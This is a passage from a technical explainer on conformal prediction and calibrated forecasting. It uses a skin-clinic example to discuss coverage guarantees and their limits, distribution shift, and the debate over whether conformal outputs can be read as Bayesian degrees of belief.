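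The connection also improves prediction intervals. Ordinary split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all cases. Van der Laan and Alaa instead have a model predict a threshold for each case, then calibrate these predictions with the Venn–Abers recipe. If no scores tie, the intervals have exactly 1 − α coverage, both overall and among cases with the same calibrated threshold.

Experiments on six datasets compared the methods at α = 0.10, measuring how far the miss rate rose above 10% among cases with similar thresholds. On bike rentals, the average excess was 10 percentage points for ordinary conformal intervals and 1.9 for the new ones, which were also 29% shorter. The gains were smaller over *conformalized quantile regression*, an established method that adapts interval lengths to each case. On a dataset of school results, ordinary conformal prediction had a slightly lower excess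 than the new method, with intervals of the same length.

The pair itself is harder to extend to numerical outcomes, because the clinic must try every value the outcome might have. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2024) does this for outcomes with known limits. Without limits, a single extreme value could move the curve arbitrarily far. For example, if the clinic is predicting the average recovery time from a rash, supposing that the new patient takes a million days to recover would make the average meaningless.

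Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, solve this by trying only the values in a conformal prediction set. If the set contains the true outcome, which has probability at least 1 − α, the range of fitted averages contains the calibrated average. For a yes/no outcome, the same method gives one probability instead of two whenever the prediction set contains only one label. However, the guarantee can now fail with probability up to α.

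*Inductive Venn-Abers and related regressors* instead replaces extreme outcomes with less extreme ones from the calibration set, and the calibration guarantee applies to the adjusted outcome. In the mildest form of the method, with 19 calibration patients, the new patient's outcome stays unchanged with probability at least 90%. Single predictions derived from the method's ranges were somewhat more accurate than those of standard regression methods on larger datasets, but not on smaller ones.

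Van der Laan and Alaa also extend the guarantee to a chosen list of subgroups, such as patients grouped by skin tone, so that the range contains a prediction whose errors average zero within every subgroup. This again widens the range. With outcomes rescaled to between 0 and 1, its average width was 0.010 on a dataset with 18,292 cases and 9 features, and 0.665 on one with 797 cases and 101 features.

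## Does an average guarantee say anything about the case at hand?

The guarantees for prediction sets, conformal predictive distributions and Venn–Abers pairs are all averages over many cases, but a doctor treats one patient at a time. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who stated the difficulty in 1942. Allport denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, any one of them has an 80% chance of reoffending, because each is certain either to reoffend or to go straight. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same objection in medicine, arguing that if every patient were unique in this sense, a doctor's own experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

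Hill's answer justifies learning from other patients, but it doesn't settle which ones to average over. The 90% coverage of a prediction set is an average over the patients a clinic might see, prediction sets of every size, and the calibration sets the clinic might have collected. In 2024 the machine learning researcher Ben Recht published a series of blog posts arguing that such guarantees are often of little use. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* summarised his objections and replied to them.

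### Patients who get less than the promised coverage

Recht's first objection, as Hullman reports it, is that a decision-maker wants a guarantee for the input at hand, and marginal coverage doesn't give one. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients belong to one group, and its sets include the true diagnosis for 95% of that group and 45% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, as promised, but for a patient outside the large group, the set is more likely than not to miss the true diagnosis. Coverage can also vary by diagnosis. If 5% of patients have melanoma, the clinic could leave melanoma out of every set and still reach 90% coverage, because those misses are only half of the 10% it is allowed.

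People can easily forget that the guarantee is an average because the prediction set depends on the patient's photograph. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Hullman, 2024) criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommended conformal prediction for producing personalised measures of uncertainty.

Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the 5% forecast for melanoma was calibrated across the 1,000 patients, but the actual rate was 21% among those whose mole had changed and 1% among the rest.

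Recht argues that scoring predictions by their average success also determines in advance which method will win. The best prediction for everyone with the same recorded data then depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them, so statistical rules beat intuitive judgement almost by definition. Consistent with this, a review from 2000 found that statistical rules were clearly better than intuitive judgement on 46% of 136 prediction tasks, about equal on 48% and clearly worse on fewer than 6%.

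A person may still know something that the data leave out. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but thought we should count how often they are right. His 1954 book collected about a dozen comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, going back to the 1920s.

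### Why nobody can promise coverage for every patient

*Conditional coverage* makes the promise separately for each input:

P(true label in the set | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee its stated coverage at each individual input for every distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) restates the result for numerical outcomes. If inputs never repeat, the prediction intervals of any method with this guarantee have infinite average length at almost every input.

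The reason resembles the argument about the coin world and the fixed world. Suppose only one patient in a million has a photograph that looks almost exactly like the new patient's, and a second world differs from the real one only in that everybody in this group has melanoma. If the clinic has 1,000 records, the chance that any of them comes from the group is about 0.1%, so the records would almost always be the same in both worlds. In the second world, a method with 90% conditional coverage has to include melanoma for these patients at least 90% of the time. In the real world it must therefore include melanoma for them at least 89.9% of the time, whatever their true risk.

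Making the group smaller closes the remaining gap. The same argument works for every diagnosis and every photograph, so each diagnosis has to be in the set at least 90% of the time, and the average set contains at least 2.7 of the three. The clinic could do as well without looking at the photographs, by listing all three diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest. An interval for recovery time would have to include every possible number of days at least 90% of the time, so its average length would be infinite.

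Vovk (2024), in *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness*, uses a simple example to show what a forecaster gives up by treating the inputs as fixed. Suppose the clinic's model has predicted recovery times for 99 patients, each with a different forecast, and has been exactly right every time. If the next patient is exchangeable with them, a wrong forecast for that patient would be the only miss among 100, and the chance that the only miss comes last is at most 1 in 100. The clinic can therefore be 99% confident that the next forecast will be exactly right. R. A. Fisher taught that regression should treat the inputs as given. On that view, the clinic can conclude nothing about the next patient without further assumptions, because the 99 records concern other inputs. Vovk recommends approximating conditional coverage rather than requiring it.

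Conditional coverage isn't always clearly the right goal. In the blog post *On conformal prediction*, John Cherian asks what is random about an image's label once all its pixels are known. If a photograph determines the diagnosis, its prediction set either contains that diagnosis or doesn't, and the only remaining randomness comes from the calibration data. This is Allport's point, and it may be literally true in this setting.

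### Coverage for groups of patients

A clinic might settle for 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of its patients. A crude way to get this is to use sets that miss the true diagnosis for at most 0.5% of all patients. Then even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5/5 = 10%. In general, a group with a share δ of the patients has a miss rate of at most α if the overall miss rate is at most αδ. But with an error level of 0.5%, the clinic needs at least 199 calibration patients before it can exclude any diagnosis, and its sets will be large.

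Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing better is possible if the guarantee must hold for every group of that size, including groups nobody has thought of. Suppose a method misses 2% of patients in the fixed world, where each photograph determines the diagnosis, and always misses the same people. Those people, together with enough others to make up 5% of the population, form a group with a 40% miss rate. The clinic can't tell this world from the coin world, so the method has to be just as cautious in both. The theorem also covers methods that spread their misses evenly by giving some patients empty sets at random, but doing this doesn't make the guarantee useful.

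The clinic can guarantee coverage for each group if it chooses the groups in advance. For age bands, it can calculate a separate threshold from the calibration patients in each band. For diagnoses, it can use the label-conditional p-values described earlier, which compare a candidate melanoma only with past melanomas. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% among melanoma patients, it needs at least nine past melanomas, or about 180 patients if one in twenty has the disease. A 1% limit requires at least 99 melanomas, or about 2,000 patients. Hullman criticises both enthusiasts who overlook the limits of marginal coverage and sceptics, including Recht, who write as though conformal methods could provide nothing more.

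Groups often overlap, because a patient may be over 60, have dark skin and live far from a hospital. Barber and colleagues give such a patient the largest threshold among all the groups the patient belongs to, with a small correction. Isaac Gibbs, Cherian and Emmanuel Candès proposed a more general condition, which Duchi, in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, builds on. Let "hit" be 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, and let w(x) be a weight that depends on the patient. The condition is

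average of w(X) × (hit − (1 − α)) = 0

for every weight function in a chosen family. A weight of 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else gives 90% coverage among the over-60s. A weight that rises smoothly with age also rules out misses that become steadily more common as patients get older. To meet the condition, the clinic fits a threshold that varies with the patient's features, using *quantile regression*, a method that estimates a chosen percentile of the scores where ordinary regression would estimate their average.

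More groups take more data. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, prove that with d groups and n calibration cases, no method based on score thresholds can guarantee a coverage error smaller than a constant times

√(d α(1 − α) / n).

Duchi proves that quantile regression on held-out data achieves this rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring the constant, the error at α = 0.10 is about 3 percentage points with ten groups and 1,000 patients. With a hundred groups it rises to 9.5 points, and reducing it to 3 would take 10,000 patients. These figures are averages, and the error is larger for rare groups. Gibbs and colleagues' version, which solves a new optimisation problem for every patient, appears to cover groups more accurately, but Duchi notes that it can be much slower.

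One might want the guarantee to hold among the patients most similar to the one at hand, without naming groups. This works with a few features but fails with many. If similarity is the distance between photographs of 10,000 pixels each, a theorem by Barber and colleagues implies that a clinic with fewer than 5,000 records can do no better than the crude method. With that many pixels, almost any subset of the patients has some neighbourhood that contains them and no others.

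Probability forecasts also need extra data for group guarantees. Areces and colleagues also study how accurately anyone can estimate a forecaster's calibration error when the check covers many groups of forecasts. The unavoidable error in that estimate grows with the fourth root of d, so going from one group to 16 doubles it, whereas the corresponding error in coverage grows with the square root and quadruples. This result is about measuring an existing forecaster's error, so it doesn't reduce the data needed to produce calibrated forecasts. Producing forecasts that are calibrated within many groups is harder and requires data at the 1/ε³ rate described earlier.

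### Sets with one diagnosis can be wrong more often

A 90% guarantee doesn't imply that sets containing a single diagnosis are right at least 90% of the time, though a doctor may reasonably assume so. Suppose 600 of the clinic's 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis and 400 get a larger set. If the larger sets contain the true diagnosis for 396 of the 400 patients, the single diagnoses need to be right for only 504 of the 600, or 84%, to bring the total to 900.

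A set that lists every diagnosis is always right, so if overall coverage is exactly 90%, the remaining sets must on average be right less than 90% of the time. (Empty sets have the opposite effect, because they always miss.) A commenter on Hullman's post calls this shortfall a serious communication problem, because people tend to trust the most decisive-looking sets most. Hullman agrees that the risk is real and suggests that a system could withhold very small sets. Recht makes the related point that people mistake the guarantee, which is about how often the algorithm is correct, for the chance that a particular prediction is correct.

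Calibrated forecasts don't have this defect, because calibration is a condition on the forecast itself. But the model has to be calibrated, and an overconfident one can be off by much more than the gap between 84% and 90%. Conformal methods can also remove part of the defect. Van der Laan and Alaa's intervals have the promised coverage among cases with the same calibrated threshold, and Zhu and colleagues' sets have it among patients who receive the same treatment.

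### The clinic has only one calibration set

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and the clinic has just one. Cherian imagines a university admissions officer who asks how far the coverage of the prediction sets in use could be from the promised level. For independent cases and scores without ties, the answer can be calculated exactly.

1. Once the clinic has fixed its threshold, its coverage is the share of all future patients whose true diagnosis scores no higher than the threshold.
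2. Replace each score by the share of patients who score no higher. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model.
3. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so the clinic's coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
4. That number is below a value c exactly when at least k of the n uniform numbers are below c. The probability of this is a binomial sum, which is the distribution function of a *Beta distribution* with parameters k and n − k + 1.

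With 100 calibration patients and α = 0.10, k is ⌈0.9 × 101⌉ = 91, so coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution. Its mean is 91/101, or 0.901, and its standard deviation is about 0.03. (Cherian's post has a misprint in the general formula that would make the first parameter 89, which doesn't fit the mean given in the same post.)

| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
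|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 0.900 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.901 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.900 | 0.009 | under 0.001% |

Among clinics with 19 calibration patients, one in five would have sets that cover less than 85% of its future patients, and it could not tell this from its 19 records. The same problem arises when a clinic calibrates by group. If it divides 1,000 patients equally among ten age bands, each band has 100, and the chance that at least one band has coverage below 85% is about 43%.

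Cherian uses this calculation to question how much the finite-sample correction matters. Without it, the clinic with 100 patients would use the 90th smallest score and have an average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The correction adds one percentage point, while the random choice of calibration patients moves coverage by about three points in either direction. The correction shrinks like 1/n, but this random variation shrinks only like 1/√n. Cherian concludes that the exact guarantee is most valuable for strict error levels and small calibration sets. Otherwise, the main contributions of split conformal prediction are the choice of score and the use of held-out data.

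A clinic can reduce its risk of low coverage by using a higher threshold. If the clinic with 100 patients uses the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, the chance that its coverage is below 90% falls to 2.4%, and average coverage rises to 95%. For the clinic with 19 patients, that chance is 13.5% even if it uses its largest score as the threshold. It would need at least 29 patients to bring the chance under 5%.

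Duchi extends this kind of assurance to coverage by group and points out that full conformal prediction can't offer it. The alternative is the setting Shafer and Vovk describe, where examples arrive in a stream and the threshold keeps changing, so an unlucky one doesn't last.

Probability forecasts are equally subject to sampling error. A clinic that estimates a 10% melanoma rate from 100 similar patients has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), also 0.03.

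### Acting on the prediction

Recht also objects that people want uncertainty estimates in order to act, and that acting changes the data and breaks exchangeability. Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, accepts that we should normally expect this when people use a model to help them decide. Recalibrating as the data change is often impossible, because the true outcome isn't available right away.

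The damage depends on what the clinic predicts. Referring a patient can't change whether a lesion is already a melanoma, so the set for that patient keeps its guarantee. But referral changes which diagnoses the clinic confirms. Suppose it refers 300 of 1,000 patients, and 45 of the 50 melanomas are among them. If only referred patients enter the records, 15% of the new calibration set has melanoma, three times the true rate. If the clinic instead records everyone it sent home as benign, five melanomas enter the records under the wrong label, and its sets will appear to miss fewer melanomas than they do. Probability forecasts fitted to the same records would be wrong for the same reasons.

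The objection is stronger for outcomes that treatment affects, such as whether a rash clears within a month. A prediction set built from patients who received a cream has no guarantee for patients who don't receive it. Zheng and Jin designed their weighting of past patients for such outcomes.

### Whether the doctor can correct a mistake

Recht also argued that if a decision-maker can correct mistakes later, it hardly matters whether the prediction bands were right, and single predictions followed by corrections are enough for nearly optimal decisions.

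Whether this works in the clinic depends on the losses. Suppose the doctor can also send patients home with an appointment in three months, with a loss of 1 for a benign lesion, 3 for eczema, and 30 for a melanoma found at the second visit. Under the model's probabilities for the new patient, the expected loss is 0.78 + 0.51 + 1.50 = 2.79, less than the loss of 4 for an immediate referral. But if the delay allows the melanoma to spread and the loss rises to 80, the expected loss becomes 5.29 and referral is better. Being able to correct an error later reduces its loss by an amount that depends on the disease, and the doctor still needs the 5% probability of melanoma to decide whether to wait. A prediction set without melanoma would not help with this calculation.

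A reader of Hullman's post made the same point about medicine, where a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the doctor with only worse options than before. Hullman adds that a prediction set might lead a hurried doctor to consider a diagnosis that a single prediction would not have suggested, but it might also distract them with diagnoses that don't apply.

In the comments, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Recht about long series of small decisions, where utilities are roughly linear and it makes sense to act on expected values and keep adapting. Gelman thought that uncertainty matters much more for one large decision with little room for correction. He also asked what counts as a single prediction. If a model gives a 60% probability that someone will vote for a candidate, the prediction could be 0.6 or "yes", and only 0.6 preserves the information. His other example is a forecast that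 a candidate will get 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 49% alone implies defeat, but with a normal distribution the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

This reply supports probability forecasts more directly than prediction sets. A 90% interval for the candidate's vote would run from about 44% to 54%. From that, a reader could tell that the result is open, but not that the chance of winning is 37%.

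### When new patients differ from old ones

Suppose coverage is 95% for the common group and 45% for the others, and a new agreement with a hospital raises the others' share from 10% to 30%. Overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 80%. If the clinic had calibrated each group to 90%, overall coverage would have stayed at 90% for any mix of the groups. Protection against a known kind of shift is therefore equivalent to coverage under every weighting in a family. Hullman warns against describing such methods as needing no further assumptions, because the user still has to choose a family that contains the shift.

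If the clinic knows how the mix has changed, it can *reweight* its old records. Suppose four of the 19 calibration patients, those with scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, had lesions that are hard to photograph, and such patients are now three times as common relative to everyone else. Each of the four then counts as three patients, and each of the other 15 counts as one. If the new patient's lesion is also hard to photograph, that patient counts as three, for a total weight of 15 + 12 + 3 = 30. The calibration patients with scores at or below the threshold must make up at least 90% of this weight, or 27. That takes all 19 of them, so the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and melanoma, with a score of 0.95, enters the set.

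Reweighting assumes that patients with a given photograph have the same disease rates as before, and that the old records include some patients of every new kind. A new camera could violate both assumptions, and no weighting of photographs from the old camera would then restore the guarantee. Hullman also points out that the nonconformity score does not itself detect such changes. It measures how badly a label fits according to the old model, which can assign a high probability to the wrong label when an image is unfamiliar.

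If the clinic can't describe the change, it can adjust the error level as results come in, using the rule that Lekeufack and colleagues apply to decisions. Suppose it starts at 0.10, raises the level by 0.005 after each set that contains the true diagnosis, and lowers it by 0.045 after each miss. There will then be between 82 and 102 misses in the first 1,000 patients, whatever order they come in and however they change. The lower limit holds because a level of one or above gives an empty set, which always misses. As with decisions, the clinic needs prompt feedback, and the guarantee covers only the total, so endlessly repeating nine sets containing every diagnosis and then one empty set would also satisfy it.

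Distribution shift reduced coverage only moderately in one test by Hullman's group. They calibrated prediction sets to include the correct label for 95% of images, then applied them to altered images. Coverage stayed above 80%, while the model's ten most probable labels included the correct one for 70% of images and its single best guess was right for 43%. The miss rate was still as much as four times the intended 5%. The sets also grew, from an average of about 11 labels to 17 for easy images and from 30 to 61 for hard ones, and sets that large leave a person to do most of the work of choosing a label.

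Probability forecasts that were calibrated on the old patients lose their calibration under the same changes, and both reweighting and online adjustment can be adapted to correct them. When only the disease rates change, the correction is simple. Suppose melanoma rises from 5% to 10% of the clinic's patients while each disease looks the same in photographs as before. The clinic multiplies every melanoma probability by 10/5 and the other probabilities by 90/95, then rescales them to sum to one. A patient with a 2% forecast moves to 4.1%, which is above the 4% at which referral is always the best action. The accuracy of the corrected forecast depends on the original probabilities, whereas a conformal method that gives past melanoma patients more weight in the same way keeps its coverage even if the model is poor.

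## Can conformal outputs be read as degrees of belief?

The 90% attached to a prediction set describes how often a procedure succeeds, whereas a Bayesian's 90% is a degree of belief about one case, given the evidence. The two can differ for the same patient. If the model gives a patient 0.72 for benign and 0.14 for each of the other diagnoses, the clinic's threshold of 0.85 produces the set {benign}. A doctor who believed the model would be 72% sure that this set contains the correct diagnosis, although the procedure has 90% coverage. Statisticians disagree about whether one account of uncertainty can include both kinds of probability.

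### Bayesian scores with conformal coverage

Few people object to getting the scores from a Bayesian model and the coverage from conformal calibration. A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters, updates it on the records to get a posterior, and averages its predictions over that posterior. The result is the *posterior predictive density*, which is higher for outcomes that are more likely under the model. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) uses this density as the score in full conformal prediction, so the prediction set excludes an outcome only if its density is unusually low.

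In Fong and Holmes's test on diabetes patients, full conformal prediction would have required 13,300 model fits, one for each of 100 candidate outcomes for each of 133 test patients. At about 22 seconds per fit, this would have taken more than three days. They instead kept the 8,000 parameter values they had already drawn from the posterior and, for each candidate outcome, gave more weight to the values that made it likely. The reweighting took less than a second.

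Fong and Holmes used data on 442 patients to predict the progress of the disease with 80% intervals. They tried a reasonable prior and one that assumed far too little noise. Interval lengths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Prior | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian length | Conformal coverage | Conformal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Too little noise | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

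The conformal intervals did not grow because conformal prediction uses only the model's ranking of outcomes from most to least plausible. The bad prior made the model overconfident but barely changed that ranking.

A prior that is wrong about where the outcomes lie can make conformal intervals wider. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, simulated counts of successes in 20 trials with a true success rate of 0.7. With a neutral prior, ordinary Bayesian intervals did as well as conformal ones. With strong priors, the Bayesian intervals could fall below their 90% coverage target, while the conformal ones stayed above it but were widest when the prior disagreed with the data.

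Combining Bayesian and conformal methods also helps when noise differs between groups. Fong and Holmes simulated five groups of ten cases with different noise levels, and fitted a model that assumed equal noise in all of them. The Bayesian 80% intervals covered 52% of outcomes in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. Conformal intervals calibrated within each group covered between 79% and 84%.

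A frequentist can use the model to get shorter intervals. Deliu and Liseo report a theorem by Peter Hoff that, under suitable conditions, a version of this score gives the smallest sets on average over the prior among all methods with at least the same coverage. The method requires extra computation and some approximation, and the reweighting can become unstable if the model is badly wrong.

The Bayesian gives up more, because the final set no longer has a 90% probability given the data. Fong and Holmes's test on 569 breast tumours, each malignant or benign, shows this. The Bayesian 80% sets contained the right label 99% of the time, because the smallest possible set is one label and the model was usually almost certain of that label. The conformal sets had 81% coverage and an average of 0.81 labels per set, so at least 19% of them were empty. Nobody can be 80% confident in an empty set,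 because every tumour is either malignant or benign, and a doctor would be better off with the Bayesian set's single label.

### From Fisher's fiducial argument to ranks

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that conformal prediction is not a form of Bayesian inference. They trace it to the *fiducial* argument, R. A. Fisher's 1930 attempt to get probabilities for unknown quantities without a prior.

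Suppose an instrument measures the thickness of a lesion, and its error is equally likely to be positive or negative. Before the measurement, there is a 50% chance that the reading will be higher than the true thickness. If the instrument then reads 2.1 mm, Fisher would conclude that the true thickness is below 2.1 mm with probability 50%. But a doctor who knows that lesions of this kind are nearly always thicker than 2.5 mm should not believe that. Fisher's fiducial argument applies the probability from before the measurement even after the reading is known, although the particular reading can change that probability.

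In conformal prediction, the rank of the new score has the same role as the instrument's error, because every rank is equally likely whatever the distribution of the data. Harold Jeffreys used ranks in this way in 1939. He held that, given two observations, a third is equally likely to fall below both, between them or above both. Fisher objected that this made sense only as a frequency under repetition. Bruce Hill later extended the rule to any number of observations, so that the next one is equally likely to fall in each gap.

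Datta and colleagues point out that it takes an extra step, which they call a *bridge*, to get from the coverage theorem to a belief about the next patient after seeing the records. A doctor takes this step when she looks at the nine recovery times that make up the conformal predictive distribution, sees that the longest was 60 days, and becomes 10% sure that this patient's rash will last longer than that. Most of Datta and colleagues' objections are to beliefs formed in this way.

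### Four differences from Bayesian updating

One objection applies directly to prediction sets. A Bayesian who knows how outcomes depend on a patient's features makes the same forecast for that patient whoever else visits the clinic, but a split conformal interval can change with the mix of patients. In an example from Datta and colleagues, forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 + x, where x is a feature between 0 and 1, such as the severity of a rash. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval is the forecast ± 2.51 if severity is spread evenly and ± 2.13 if mild cases predominate, as in their second distribution. Two patients with identical rashes can therefore get different intervals at different clinics, and the narrower interval would cover only 84% of the evenly spread patients.

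This dependence on the mix of patients matters to any clinic that moves a calibrated model to a new site, but it comes partly from the choice of score. If the clinic divides each error by 1 + x, the scores have the same distribution for every mix of patients, and the interval is ± 1.645 × (1 + x) at both sites. The dependence disappears to the extent that the model estimates the noise correctly.

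The next two results concern an agent who follows Hill's rule at every sample size. The rule conflicts with ordinary probability theory after a single observation, because it assigns equal probability to the next rash lasting longer or shorter than the first, however long the first lasted.

Suppose two patients' recovery times are exchangeable and never tie, and we rate each time from 0 to 1, with longer times rated higher. By the rule, the first patient has an even chance of taking longer, whatever their recovery time. So if we count the first patient's rating only when they take longer, and zero otherwise, the average is half the overall average rating. The average is the same if we count the first patient's rating only when they are quicker. Because the times are exchangeable, we can swap the patients in this second case, so the second patient's rating, counted only when the first takes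 longer, also has that average. But whenever the first patient takes longer, the first rating is higher, so the two averages cannot be equal.

Datta and colleagues take the general result from David Lane and William Sudderth, who studied Hill's rule in 1975. No ordinary probability distribution over an endless exchangeable sequence produces beliefs that follow this rule at every step. Such beliefs do exist if one drops *countable additivity*, the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Spreading belief evenly along an infinite line, for example, violates this requirement.

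Such beliefs are open to a *Dutch book*, a collection of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Lane and Sudderth found an event whose overall probability is lower than its probability in each of infinitely many exclusive cases. Suppose the agent gives the event a probability of 0.6 overall and 0.9 in each case. The agent sells a ticket for £0.60 that pays £1 if the event happens, then buys it back for £0.90 once the case is known. The agent loses £0.30 in every case, whether or not the event happens.

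This should not worry someone who makes finitely many decisions. With finitely many cases, the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities in each, so it can't be lower than all of them. Hill showed that some beliefs follow the rule at every sample size and respect the finite laws of probability. By de Finetti's betting theorem, no finite collection of bets can guarantee a loss against them. In the proof that Datta and colleagues sketch, the cases concern the infinitely distant part of the sequence, so a bettor would have to learn something about infinitely many future patients. The argument also does not apply to a clinic that only reports prediction sets.

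Based on its nine records, a clinic that bet on ranks would have to give a 10% chance to a rash lasting more than 60 days. A bettor who knows that only one rash in a thousand lasts that long could sell the clinic a ticket for 10p that pays £1 if the rash does, though the ticket is worth only 0.1p on average. The clinic would lose money on average from this one bet, as it would with any forecast that left out relevant knowledge.

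The fourth result is that forecasts which are both conformal and Bayesian are *meagre* among all possible forecasting rules, meaning rare in the topological sense that fractions are rare among the numbers on a line. Datta and colleagues say that this does not make agreement unlikely for any particular data. The result is even weaker as evidence against conformal prediction, because its proof uses only the fact that conformal forecasts discard some information in the records. Bayesian forecasts for exchangeable data discard the order of the records, so the same proof shows that they are meagre too.

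Datta and colleagues also use classical decision theory to show that reducing data to ranks loses information that matters for some decisions. In their most extreme example, the ranks contain no information about whether an average is positive or negative. That example doesn't apply to split conformal prediction, which keeps the actual values of the scores, but a milder loss still occurs. The clinic's model gave patients A and B melanoma probabilities of 1% and 4%, and their p-values were identical even though their best actions differed.

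The strongest practical objection is that a conformal set, unlike a probability, has no rule for updating on new evidence. Among the 1,000 patients with a calibrated 5% forecast for melanoma, a changed mole was about five times as common in those with the disease (42 of 50) as in the others (158 of 950). Bayes' rule combines these figures with the 5% forecast to give 21%. For a patient with the set {benign, eczema}, the clinic could recalibrate on patients with changed moles, but it could not work out the new set from the old one. Datta and colleagues therefore advise carrying a probability model through any chain of decisions and applying conformal calibration only as a final check. They add that their analysis shows these failures can happen, but not how often or how badly.

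### A Bayesian route to the conformal threshold

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, derive the standard conformal rules by Bayesian reasoning. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few points on it. It starts with a prior over possible curves, updates on the observed points, and produces a probability distribution for the area.

Here the area is the average loss that a rule, such as a fixed threshold, will have on future patients.

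1. Line up all future patients in order of their loss, from smallest to largest, along a line of length 1. The curve of losses can only rise, and the area under it is the average loss.
2. The n calibration patients give n heights on this curve, ℓ₁ ≤ … ≤ ℓₙ. Their positions along the line are unknown.
3. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the positions behave like n random cuts in a stick of length 1, whatever that distribution is. Call the lengths of the n + 1 pieces U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁.
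4. Because the curve never falls, it is no higher than ℓᵢ anywhere on the i-th piece. On the last piece it is no higher than B, the largest possible loss.
5. The average loss is therefore at most L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B.

The fourth step avoids choosing a prior over curves by assuming the worst curve that fits the points. This leaves a probability distribution for L⁺.

Each piece of the stick has an average length of 1/(n + 1), so the average of L⁺ is (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1). Conformal risk control is the rule that keeps this average at or below the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this rule gives the threshold of split conformal prediction. In this sense, the conformal rules use only the mean of L⁺, while Snell and Griffiths can use its full distribution.

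For the clinic's 19 calibration scores, the distribution of the miss rate depends on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Distribution of the miss rate | Mean | Probability that it is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Beta(3, 17) | 15% | 29% |
| 0.85 | Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 58% |
| 0.95 | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 86% |

The conformal threshold of 0.85 meets the 10% target on average, but the clinic would be only 58% sure that its own miss rate is at most 10%. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the lowest threshold that meets the target with 95% probability. None of the 19 scores is high enough for that, so the clinic would have to list all three diagnoses for every patient.

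They compared their rule with the conformal one and with a more cautious method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. Each test used 10,000 random splits or simulations. The table gives the share of runs in which the true loss exceeded the target, with the average interval length or set size in brackets.

| Test | Conformal rule | Hoeffding rule | Snell and Griffiths |
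|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated losses, 10 calibration cases | 21.2% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Simulated intervals, 200 cases | 46.2% (7.99) | 0% (14.29) | 3.4% (9.50) |
| Objects in photographs, 1,000 cases | 45.1% (2.92) | 0% (3.57) | 5.4% (3.04) |

The conformal rule is designed to meet the target loss on average, so overshooting in nearly half the runs is unsurprising. Snell and Griffiths wanted at most 5% of runs to overshoot. They narrowly missed that goal with the photographs and met it by a wide margin in the smallest test, where the average loss was 0.18 and the target was 0.40. Their method gave much shorter intervals than the Hoeffding rule, but the Hoeffding rule is a loose baseline.

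For miss rates, a frequentist could have chosen the same thresholds. The Beta distributions in the clinic's table describe how coverage varies from one calibration set to another, restated for misses. Snell and Griffiths read them as probabilities given the clinic's own calibration set. This is the fiducial step again, since the random cuts describe the positions before anyone sees the losses, but the derivation keeps using them afterwards. Snell and Griffiths note that they condition only on the order of the losses, not their values.

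That restricts their claim that the bound holds for any prior. Suppose a hospital has used the threshold of 0.85 on 10,000 similar patients and missed the diagnosis in 20% of them. After seeing 19 more records, its doctors would still be almost certain that the miss rate is near 20%, but the formula would give an 80% probability that it is 15% or less. The bound holds for people who have no information about where the observed losses lie among all losses, which fairly describes many users with a new model and a small calibration set.

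The distribution describes a rule's average loss over future patients, not the probability that a particular patient has melanoma. It can therefore help a clinic decide whether to deploy a threshold, but not whether to refer that patient.

### Reading p-values as a set of distributions

The link that Datta and colleagues criticise requires a single probability distribution. In *imprecise probability*, an agent can instead hold a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, so its belief in an event has a lower and an upper value. Arthur Dempster had already given his rank-based probabilities lower and upper values in the 1960s.

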